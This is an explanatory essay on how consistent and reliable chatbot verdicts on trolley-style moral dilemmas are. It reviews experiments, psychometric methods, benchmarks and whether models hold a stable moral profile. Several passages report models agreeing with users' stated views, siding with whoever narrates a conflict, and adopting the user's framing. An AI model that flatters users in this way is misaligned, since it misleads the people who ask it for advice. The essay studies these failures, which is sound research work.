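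When a chatbot gives contradictory verdicts and its advice influences users, people who ask the same question can reach different judgments for no moral reason. Without that influence, the contradictions would mainly be a problem for researchers, and a chatbot that always gave the same verdict would at least give all users the same advice.

How often this happens depends on how evenly the chatbot's verdicts are split. Suppose it recommends pushing with probability q and otherwise recommends not pushing. Two users who ask separately will get opposite advice with probability 2q(1 − q). In the first experiment, the direction of ChatGPT's advice decided the verdict for at least 38% of the analysed participants. For two users who would respond to the advice in the same way, the probability of ending up with opposite judgments is therefore at least:

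0.38 × 2q(1 − q)

This figure is 19% if the chatbot is evenly split and less than 4% if it gives one verdict 95% of the time. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how often the chatbot contradicts itself, and that rate is missing from the first experiment. The calculation also assumes that the effect on those participants applies to real users, which is uncertain.

When the phrasing of a question decides the verdict, the effects on users may be less evenly spread. Someone who already favours saving the five may ask about saving lives, while someone who opposes the sacrifice may ask about killing an innocent person. If the chatbot follows the phrasing, each will get advice that supports their existing view, and may take it as independent confirmation. This effect would add to any tendency of the model to agree with opinions that users state openly.

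Making the chatbot consistent would remove these differences, but it would also move everyone in the same direction. On the same figures, 44% of users would favour pushing if the chatbot's advice were evenly split, 63% if it always recommended pushing, and 25% if it always opposed it. This concern is realistic, since each chatbot that Lyu and colleagues built moved its users towards the principles it had been given. The researchers warn that whoever chooses those principles could shape many people's morality without those people noticing.

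If nobody knows which verdict is right, and a consistent chatbot is equally likely to give either, the expected number of users who end up with the wrong judgment is the same as with an evenly split chatbot. But the consistent chatbot moves all users towards one answer, so it gives the wrong verdict to all of them or none, whereas the split chatbot misleads some users whichever verdict is right.

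That is a real advantage, but a poor reason to prefer inconsistent advice. People can publicly examine and criticise a consistent verdict, and the provider can correct it if the reasons for it turn out to be bad. If the verdict changes from one user to the next, there is no single position to examine. Random advice also doesn't preserve the diversity of people's considered opinions, because it replaces some of those opinions with randomly chosen ones. Still, a chatbot that gives the same bad advice every time may do more harm than one that gives it half the time.

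### Declining, giving both sides and asking again

Krügel and colleagues recommend designing chatbots to decline questions that require a moral stance. This would remove the influence of a recommendation if the chatbot declined every time. In the switch case, later models sometimes declined and sometimes chose, which leaves users who do get a verdict as exposed to its influence as before. The researchers also acknowledge that, while a chatbot can easily learn to recognise the trolley problem, everyday moral questions are harder to spot, and a chatbot that declined all of them would be of little use.

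They would ideally have the chatbot give arguments on both sides along with a caveat. The finding that a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one gives this some support, since it suggests that removing the recommendation could remove most of the influence. But none of these experiments tested a balanced answer. Wolff came closest by showing people advice from an AI system and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, people followed the advice whose content they found more helpful and did not generally prefer either source. A balanced answer might therefore still sway people if one side's arguments appeal to them more.

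Ostermaier suggests asking ChatGPT for the cons if it has given the pros, checking with another chatbot and talking to other people. Users can also repeat the question in a new chat each time, which reveals some contradictions directly. As with Madur's three repeats, though, a few matching answers are weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

Warning users that an adviser is unreliable may not stop its advice from influencing them. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) describes an experiment on a conflict between friendship and duty in which participants learned that an algorithm based its advice on the views of convicted criminals. The algorithm influenced them as much as an impartial human adviser did. This suggests that people judge the advice itself and largely ignore what they know about its source. Showing users two opposite answers to the same question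 might work better than a general warning, because nobody can follow both.

Deciding before asking for advice does not fully protect users from its influence either. In another of Wolff's studies, participants decided, received advice, and then decided again. They were much less likely to keep their decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they had first chosen the sacrifice. Writing down their first answer would at least let users see that they had changed their minds, which participants in the first ChatGPT experiment had no way to check.

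The researchers' preferred remedy is to educate users about ethics and how chatbots work so that they have firmer views of their own, but the researchers have not tested it. There also seems to be no published experiment that warns users specifically about contradictory verdicts. Researchers could run one by giving one group a single answer from a chatbot, a second group the same answer with a warning that the chatbot often says the opposite, and a third group both answers. If the warning worked, the direction of the advice would affect users' judgments less in the second group than in the first.

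## Whether a battery score can be reliable when single verdicts are not

Although a user usually acts on one verdict, a researcher can average many. The best statistical defence of dilemma batteries is that random errors in single answers tend to cancel out in the average. A model that leans towards sacrifice may answer no on one dilemma by chance, but over ten dilemmas it should still answer yes more often than a model that leans the other way.

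### How adding dilemmas raises reliability

Psychologists calculate the benefit with the Spearman–Brown formula. If one item has reliability r, the average of k similar items has reliability:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single dilemma with a reliability of 0.30 is almost useless for comparing two respondents, but ten of them can rank respondents fairly well. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their combined score has a reliability of 3 ÷ 3.7, or 0.81. The combined score is more reliable because lasting differences between respondents shift every item in the same direction and add up, while independent errors partly cancel.

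Questionnaires designed for language models can be even more reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) split each scale's items into two halves, correlated the halves, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the full scale's reliability. The estimates ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, and scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or more. A model's battery score can therefore be highly repeatable, but it is not necessarily valid, because the models' answers about themselves did not match their behaviour.

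The formula also assumes that the errors on different items are independent. That is often false for chatbots, because the items usually share a prompt format.

### Errors that more dilemmas or replies cannot remove

Suppose every dilemma in a battery ends with "Should I do it? Answer yes or no." A model with a strong bias towards "no" will score lower on all of them, and combining the answers into one score will not cancel out the error.

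Suppose 30% of the variance in single answers comes from lasting differences between models, 20% from each model's reaction to the format, and 50% from independent noise. Averaging ten dilemmas reduces the noise from 50 to 5 but leaves the other two parts unchanged. A second battery in the same format would correlate with the first at 50 ÷ 55, or 0.91, so a researcher who used only one format would have no reason to suspect a problem. But a battery in a different format would correlate with the first at only 30 ÷ 55, or 0.55, instead of the 0.81 that the formula predicts. Even with unlimited dilemmas, that correlation could not exceed 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60.

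*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found something similar in models that grade other systems' output. A standard coefficient of internal consistency stayed high in several tests where changing the prompt greatly changed the scores.

Sending the same prompt more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from its wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that resampling measures the noise of the random draw while holding the phrasing fixed. GPT-4o's share of yes answers on the switch case was 14%, 14%, 100% and 99% under Himmelreich's four wordings. With 100 replies per wording, the standard error of a 14% share is about 3.5 percentage points. The four shares average 57% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the standard error of their average is 49 ÷ √4, or about 25 points. Collecting 10,000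 replies per wording would cut the standard error of the 14% share to 0.35 points but leave the standard error of the average at about 25.

The standard error of 25 points assumes that the four wordings are a random sample of all the ways to ask the question, which they are not. One is about whether pulling the lever is permissible, which is a slightly different question. Without that wording, the average falls to 43% and the standard error rises to 29 points.

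*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that adding items to a dataset narrows the usual confidence interval but does not reduce the error from the choice of prompt or grading model. The interval therefore misses the true value more often as the dataset grows. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small.

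Wording is not always a major source of error, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all the effects of wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. But a small average effect can result from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out. In Messing's safety data, the average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while differences in how the same change of wording affected each grading model accounted for another 12.4%.

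### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variation in scores into parts called variance components. For chatbot verdicts, five sources matter most.

| Source | Example from OpenAI models | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o said yes to the original switch prompt 14% of the time, o3-mini 100% | nothing, if the aim is to compare models |
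| Dilemma | With the case described, GPT-4o always said yes to the switch and never to the footbridge | more dilemmas |
| Wording | Describing the switch case raised GPT-4o's yes answers from 14% to 100% | more wordings |
| Occasion | GPT-4o's yes answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days | sessions on different days |
| Sample | GPT-4o gave different verdicts to identical requests on the same day | more replies |

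The sources can also interact. The four models Himmelreich tested differed widely on the original switch prompt but hardly at all once the prompt described the case, so most of the apparent difference between them came from how they reacted to the wording.

An analysis of variance on Himmelreich's 16 results for the switch case shows how large this effect is. Consistent differences between models have a variance of about 260 squared percentage points, and the models' differing reactions to wording have a variance of about 570. The reliability of a ranking of the models on this dilemma is then:

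model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of wordings)

The estimated reliability is 0.32 for one wording and 0.65 for four, and reaching 0.90 would take about 20 wordings. A researcher who resampled only one wording would calculate a reliability above 0.99. These estimates are very rough, because there were only four models and GPT-4o accounts for most of the interaction. Leaving out the question about permissibility raises the estimate for one wording to 0.47.

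*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem in simulated data on models that grade language learners' writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93, but reliability fell to 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Running the same prompt five times raised it only to 0.78, whereas four requests split across two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the size of each source of error, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence of how real models behave.

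### The marginal action likelihood

Researchers can reduce the influence of wording by averaging over several versions of each question. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used this approach to survey 28 models. The survey had 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. GPT-4 generated the clear scenarios, and another OpenAI model expanded a set of 100 ambiguous ones that the researchers had written. The researchers then removed duplicates and incoherent examples from both sets.

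Each scenario offered two actions. The researchers asked about it in three styles: choosing A or B, repeating the preferred action, and answering whether one action was preferable to the other. They used both orders of the actions, which made six question forms, and started a fresh conversation for every request. At a temperature of 1, they collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They then calculated how often the model chose each action under each form and averaged the results:

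marginal action likelihood = sum over forms of (weight of the form × share of valid replies choosing the action)

Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six forms equally, but they acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers on the switch case is 57% when the four wordings are weighted equally. It would be 23% if 90% of users used one of the first two wordings.

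In the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that human annotators preferred. In the ambiguous scenarios, most were close to undecided, but several of the larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75.

Newer models look more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer took their dilemmas from the ambiguous scenarios and tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same method. For 19 of the 22 models, the median likelihood of breaking the moral rule at stake was below 50%, and for most providers' newer releases it was below 25%. Most models had likelihoods near 0% or 100% on many individual scenarios.

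The comparison with 2023 is inexact because Sauter and Schirmer kept only scenarios in which exactly one action broke the rule, and edited some of them. Still, an average near 0% or 100% is good evidence of stability across the six forms. If the average over six equally weighted forms is 5%, no single form can be above 30%. An average of 25% is weaker evidence, since one form could be at 100% while the other five averaged 10%.

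### What the average hides

An average near the middle is much harder to interpret. GPT-4o averaged 57% yes across the four wordings, but it said yes either 14% of the time or almost always, depending on the wording. A model that said yes 57% of the time under every wording would have the same average.

Scherrer and colleagues therefore also reported a measure called question-form consistency. With two possible verdicts, it is:

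1 − (normalized entropy of the average − average of the normalized entropies for each form)

The consistency score equals 1 if every form produces the same mixture of verdicts. For the four wordings given to GPT-4o, it is 0.33 if every reply other than yes counts as a single category. That is well below 0.6, the threshold Scherrer and colleagues used for a model's average over scenarios.

Excluding non-answers, as Scherrer and colleagues did with invalid replies, can reverse that conclusion. Doing so here raises GPT-4o's average from 57% to 74% yes and its consistency from 0.33 to 0.69, which is above the threshold. But it also removes about 70% of the replies to the first two wordings, and with them most of the evidence that the wording mattered.

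When a model gave no valid reply to a question form, both teams recorded a likelihood of 0.5. A model that always refused would therefore get the same score as one that was evenly split. This probably had little effect on Sauter and Schirmer's results, because for most models fewer than 5% of replies were refusals or invalid. It could matter more for a case like the footbridge, where o3-mini refused Himmelreich's original prompt 86% of the time. With ten replies, there would be a 22% chance of getting no verdict. The model would then score 0.5, even though it said no six times as often as yes when it did choose.

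Averaging over dilemmas also hides differences. Sauter and Schirmer point out that a model can average about 50% either because it is undecided on every scenario or because it firmly approves of some violations and firmly rejects others, so they also reported the share of scenarios on which each model was within ten percentage points of an even split.

Averaging verdicts over both orders of the options may not remove an order effect. Lin (2025) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that averaging over formats reduces bias only to the extent that the effects are symmetric. If one order raises the share of yes answers by 30 points and the other lowers it by 10, the average is still 10 points too high.

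### The Greatest Good Benchmark

Some researchers give models a questionnaire about utilitarianism instead of a set of dilemmas. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's welfare at one's own expense. The other four measure instrumental harm, or willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, and are the closest to sacrificial dilemmas. One is about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

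In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with words only and some with numbers, and in several they reversed the order of the options or the meaning of the numbers. Each model reasoned about each statement and then rated it, repeating this ten times per version at a temperature of 0.5. This produced 540 ratings per model, including 240 on instrumental harm.

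Most models rejected instrumental harm more strongly than people did. Of the 11 models with a reported score, ten averaged below the human sample's 3.31 on those statements. Many models also endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than people did, so a single utilitarianism score would have been misleading. Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm. Its average over all nine statements is 3.97, not far from the human average of 3.50, although it differed greatly from people on both sets of statements.

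Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of their 30 measurements because the ratings varied too much. They acknowledge choosing the cutoff by looking at a histogram. Four of the five were scores for instrumental harm, so the benchmark has no harm score for four of its 15 models. Readers who see only the remaining scores will overestimate how consistently models answer questions about sacrifice.

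The cutoff also did not isolate inconsistent answers, because the standard deviation combined differences between statements, instructions and runs. A model that always rated three harm statements 1 and the fourth 7 would be perfectly consistent, but its standard deviation would be 2.6, and the researchers discarded measurements with standard deviations as low as 2.28. A model that picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would have a standard deviation of 0.8 and would have been kept.

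Random sampling seems to explain little of the variation. When Marraffini and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in sampling, the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's harm ratings rose from 2.29 to 2.51. Most of that model's variation must therefore have come from differences in the statements or the instructions, but the published figures do not separate the two.

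The benchmark does provide some support for the averaging defence. The researchers gave nine of the models 90 new statements, and for eight of the nine the average harm rating changed by less than half a point, so the scores were not peculiar to the four original statements. But GPT-4 wrote the new statements using the originals as examples, and the instructions were the same, so any errors caused by the instructions would have remained.

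Like this benchmark, *Right vs. Right* (2024) excluded inconsistent models, in its case those whose answers to four versions of a prompt agreed less often than Llama 3 8B's, which were unanimous on 47.4% of scenarios. It then analysed only the scenarios on which a model's four answers agreed. Such results describe the models' preferences where they are stable, but cannot be used to estimate how often they are stable.

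Researchers still use the Oxford scale, sometimes in a shortened form. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave it to models working in groups, and *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) used only the first six statements, three of which concern harm. The Spearman–Brown formula also predicts how much reliability a scale loses when it is shortened. If four harm statements had a reliability of 0.70, three would have about 0.64.

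### Weaker correlations and uncertain rankings

An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything else, except by chance or through shared errors. The expected correlation between two measures is:

true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the first measure's reliability, even if the second is perfectly reliable. Lin gives the example of a reliability of 0.40, which limits the correlation to 0.63. The human test-retest figure of 0.66 for single dilemmas limits it to 0.81. If both measures had a reliability of 0.66, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.66. A weak correlation between a model's battery score and its behaviour could therefore reflect poor measurement.

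The limit applies only if the errors in the two measures are independent. If both ask yes-or-no questions, models biased towards "no" will score low on both, which could create a correlation even if no moral disposition underlies it. A correlation based on few models is also imprecise. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.80.

Low reliability also makes rankings uncertain. If errors are normally distributed, two models whose true scores are half a standard deviation apart will appear in the wrong order about 27% of the time at a reliability of 0.66, and about 13% of the time at 0.90.

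In the Greatest Good Benchmark, the averages for the 11 models with harm scores correlate at 0.90 between temperatures of 0.5 and 0. The ranking is therefore broadly stable, though four models in the middle changed places.

| Model | Harm score at temperature 0.5 | Harm score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 2.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.11 | 1.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.12 | 2.00 |

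Even the 0.90 is probably too optimistic, because both tests used the same statements and instructions.

Rankings are least reliable when the models are alike, because even a modest error can then change the order. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from four companies had very similar moral priorities, with care and fairness at the top, but that their choices changed with the number of options.

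### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a battery score only if they know which sources of error the researchers averaged out and which remain. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which repeats the same prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, which compares equivalent wordings. A study that reports only test-retest reliability omits the error due to wording, which may be larger. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variance in AI test results.

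The table combines parts of Kishore's checklist and Himmelreich's recommendations with what the benchmarks above left unclear.

| Minimum to report | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including several equivalent wordings and both option orders | whether the score depends on one phrasing |
| Shares of yes, no and non-answers for each dilemma and wording | whether the average hides a split or a refusal |
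| Number of replies per prompt and the rules for turning them into verdicts | how much error comes from sampling and coding |
| Model snapshot, settings, dates and system fingerprint, with results from at least two days | whether the model's behaviour changed over time |
| Reliability, with a statement of what varied between the repetitions | whether the figure covers wording or only resampling |
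| A margin of error that includes variation between wordings and, for general claims, between dilemmas | whether differences between models exceed the error |
| Exclusion rules set in advance, and results with and without the excluded models | whether the researchers kept only the consistent models |

Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Testing twenty dilemmas in six wordings each, with ten replies per wording on each of two days, would take 2,400 requests per model. Pfeffer and colleagues sent 2,000 requests per model to test two dilemmas in one wording each.

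## Whether unstable verdicts rule out a stable moral profile

Researchers usually collect verdicts for what they might reveal about the model. Pfeffer and colleagues took theirs as evidence of a shift in the models' ethical stances, which implies a lasting disposition behind the yes answers. Unstable verdicts suggest a short argument against such claims:

1. A respondent with a moral profile is disposed to judge like cases alike.
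2. Chatbots' verdicts change when nothing morally relevant has changed.
3. So the verdicts do not show that chatbots have a moral profile.

The conclusion concerns only the evidence. A model might have a disposition that the prompts failed to bring out, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. It is a stronger claim that the model has no disposition. Himmelreich describes an "eliminativist" reading that makes this claim, in which a model constructs a new answer in each context and different prompts trigger different modes of reasoning. He adds that he cannot tell from his data whether this reading is correct or the model has a hidden disposition.

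Having a stable moral profile cannot require judging like cases alike every time, or the people who reverse about 14% of their verdicts within a week would not have one either. And since many chatbot verdicts hardly ever change, the argument from unstable verdicts can show only that particular models lack a stable profile on particular kinds of case.

### A profile as a stable probability

Suppose a chatbot approves of pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma 70% of the time, regardless of the wording or the day. Two of its replies would agree only 58% of the time, but the 70% rate would still be a stable property of the model, like the bias of a loaded die. A moral profile could then be a set of probabilities, and variation between single verdicts would not be evidence against it.

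This is a reasonable way to loosen the first premise, but the probability of a yes answer then has to stay roughly the same when irrelevant details change. GPT-4o's probability was not stable on the switch case, where its share of yes answers ranged from 14% to 100% across wordings on one day.

To form a moral profile, the probabilities for different cases should also fit together. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2. The researchers described seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which was worse in every pair. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. They then checked whether each set fitted any of three patterns.

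| Pattern | What it requires | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | the same, at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | the model could be drawing a ranking at random each time and following it | 13 of 60 |

The mixture comes closest to the idea of a profile as a probability, and it limits how often a model can give each verdict. If a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time, and B worse than C 90% of the time, then at least 80% of the rankings it draws must have A worse than B and B worse than C. Those rankings also have A worse than C, so the model must judge A worse than C at least 80% of the time. A model that did so only 60% of the time could not be drawing from any mixture of rankings, though it could be following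 one ranking loosely.

In 60% of sets, the models' choices between pairs of wrongs formed a consistent ranking, which is more often than chance would produce. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, the probability of a consistent ranking would be 7! ÷ 2²¹, or about 0.2%.

But some of that order may have nothing to do with morality. If the pairs always listed the wrongs in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the presentation would reverse that ranking. Grok came close to this on one set, where physical harm dropped from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. Across all five models, reversing the presentation changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons, although even a swap between two neighbours counted as a change.

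When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of those from the separate sets. The researchers call it an artefact of averaging. That may be too harsh, because an average can reveal a general tendency that the details of each set obscure. But that tendency poorly predicts the model's choices in any one set, and those choices are what a user sees. The researchers also read the probabilities from the first token of the reply, with reasoning switched off, so the models might do better with it switched on.

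### Steady verdicts on one case

GPT-4o's verdicts are unstable only on some dilemmas. Across Himmelreich's four wordings of the footbridge case, 397 of its 400 replies were "no" and none were "yes". The premise that verdicts change for no moral reason is false of this model on this case, so the argument cannot rule out a disposition to reject the push.

It is less clear what that disposition is. GPT-4o may be applying a rule against using people as a means, reacting to violence, or repeating the answer that most often accompanies this case in its training data. New cases could distinguish between these explanations. For example, dropping the victim through a trapdoor removes the push but still uses the body to stop the trolley. If GPT-4o gave the trapdoor a favorable verdict, its unfavorable verdict on the footbridge would seem to depend on the push.

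Verdicts on a wider range of cases rarely fit a single label. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios, including the footbridge case, taking one's own son off a ventilator to save five patients, and lying on a résumé. The researchers scored some of each model's answers as utilitarian and others as deontological, so neither label describes these models across the whole set. This mix is not necessarily inconsistent, since a respondent with a more detailed set of principles would also give both kinds of answer.

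### Whether refusals hide a steady leaning

If Himmelreich is right that refusals hid GPT-4o's disposition to approve of pulling the lever, then the model's verdict never really changed, even when it refused to give one. In the same way, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking.

His supplementary results include two wordings that test this idea. One was "Should you pull the lever?" The other was "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with the answer options "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". The last column of the table leaves out non-answers.

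| Wording of the switch case | Non-answers | Share of choices in favour of pulling |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?" | 69% | 45% |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 3% | 39% |
| "Should I NOT pull the lever?" | 44% | 98% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 0% | 99% |
| Case described, "Should I pull the lever?" | 0% | 100% |

How often GPT-4o refused to choose does not explain which way it chose. With the wording "Should you", it almost always chose, mostly against pulling the lever. With "Should I NOT", it avoided choosing 44% of the time, but nearly all the choices it made were in favour of pulling. If GPT-4o had a firm yes behind its refusals, it should have favoured pulling under "Should you" as well.

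Himmelreich could reply that "should you" might be a question about the chatbot, and that a model could hold that an AI system should leave the lever alone even if a person should pull it. But no single leaning, towards an act or a word, accounts for the whole table. A leaning towards the word "no" would also explain the first three rows, where "no" was always more common than "yes", but not why GPT-4o said yes 100 times out of 100 once the prompt described the case.

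Himmelreich also writes that a model's failure to engage is not evidence of its underlying moral stance. That seems right. A refusal does not show either that GPT-4o opposes pulling the lever or that it secretly approves.

### Newer models and real differences in meaning

Some models are much steadier than GPT-4o. In the ranking experiment, GPT-5.2 loosely followed a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and firmly followed one in six, while each of the other four models firmly followed one in at most one set. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each model. Newer models can still be unstable. The action rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases of the same scenario.

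A model can also keep its verdict but change its rationale. Madur compared the ethical theory each model named for its answers when its reasoning mode was on and when it was off. In all five models, this label changed more often than the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 1% of scenarios and its label on 9%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on 8% and its label on 19%. Some of these changes are resampling noise, and a model's label for its own answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Still, a moral profile based on these labels would change more often than the model's verdicts.

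Another objection is that a model may be responding to a real difference in meaning between two wordings. The objection is fair when one prompt asks what the user should do and the other asks what is permissible, but it does not explain the effect of option order or the nine-day drift.

### The same word for opposite acts

Giving the same verdict every time would not establish that a model has a moral profile. On the original switch prompt, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini each said yes 100 times out of 100, so any measure of reliability would rate them equally. When the question was "Should I NOT pull the lever?", a model that favours pulling should have answered no. o3-mini did so every time, but GPT-4o-mini said yes 91 times, which meant leaving the lever alone.

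GPT-4o-mini may have misread the negation, or it may associate the trolley problem with the word "yes". Either way, its "yes" is very weak evidence of which act it favours. If half of all users asked the original question and half asked the negated one, someone who saw only "yes" and guessed that it meant pulling the lever would be right 52% of the time.

The model does not always answer yes, since 93% of its replies to the original footbridge prompt rejected the push. Himmelreich did not test a negated version of that case, so it is unclear whether those answers would have been any more consistent. The check takes only 100 requests, and without it the two models would have looked identical.

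### Training a model to be consistent

GPT-4o-mini's result could be a quirk of one small model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide more general evidence that consistency and validity don't always go together, because they trained a model and measured both properties before and after training.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, and a logic program checked that each one involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. It then compared the answers in each set of eight in pairs, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won most often.

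The researchers tested the model on dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' survey, posts asking for advice, and fables with a known moral. They also tried a method that needs fewer resources, putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
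| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the effect of option order. It also made the advice much more direct, with "must" and "should" appearing far more often whichever ethical standpoint the model was arguing from. But the model was no better at resisting a one-sided story. When given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still agreed with both narrators about as often as before. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables.

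The contrast was even sharper with the worked examples. They nearly eliminated the effect of option order, yet the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. They did reduce its tendency to side with the narrator, so greater consistency does not make every other problem worse. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict adopts the most readily available premise, usually the user's, but they have not tested this explanation.

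The evidence is limited because Gemma-4 4B is small and the researchers trained each version only once. The model also scored its own acceptance of users' framing, although a larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase, of 4.3 points. Accuracy on the fables fell by only about three points. The experiment therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a model can become much more consistent without its moral judgment improving, and a researcher who checked only option order would have counted the training as a success.

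### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that a model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations.

Testing for a stable moral profile means checking both that a model changes its answer when something relevant changes and that it keeps its answer when something irrelevant does. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. Most of the experiments on wording and format test only irrelevant changes, so a model could pass them by answering no to every question.

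Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that the model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, the danger is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. This danger is especially acute for the trolley problem, and to address it Haas and colleagues propose writing new questions that a model cannot have seen. Another obstacle is that moral questions mix many relevant and irrelevant considerations.

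The third obstacle, pluralism, would excuse unstable verdicts only if they varied with the culture or the values at issue. Moral norms differ between cultures, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the problem, a model can answer from several incompatible perspectives and need not have one stable standpoint. Perhaps a chatbot with users all over the world ought to do this. But a verdict that changes with the order of two options does not represent anyone's values, and only 13 of the 60 sets in the ranking experiment fitted a mixture of rankings.

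May does not believe current AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. Tests for moral competence are still at an early stage. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features of a story after changes that should not matter. This method does not need another model to mark the answers as right or wrong, but it again tests consistency, so a model that always picked out the same wrong feature would pass.

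### What sacrificial verdicts measure in people

Calling a verdict "utilitarian" raises a separate problem of validity, which psychologists have debated for human respondents. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several also show more concern for everyone's good.

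In the first study, 194 Americans judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (r = 0.29) and were more lenient about misconduct such as padding an expense account (r = 0.25). In the second, 283 people also said how much of a $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who approved of more sacrifices offered slightly less (r = −0.12). After the researchers adjusted for psychopathy, no clear relationship remained (r = −0.07).

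These correlations are weak, and unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. But the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about −0.19 to 0.05, so a strong positive link is unlikely even allowing for poor reliability. A bigger worry is that the donation was hypothetical. Kahane notes in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that egoists, like utilitarians, reject many conventional moral rules, which is a reason not to expect a link.

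Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They use "utilitarian" for any judgment that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive or philosophy. They found that philosophers who identify as utilitarian or consequentialist were especially likely to approve of the sacrifice, so the verdicts do have some connection with utilitarian theory.

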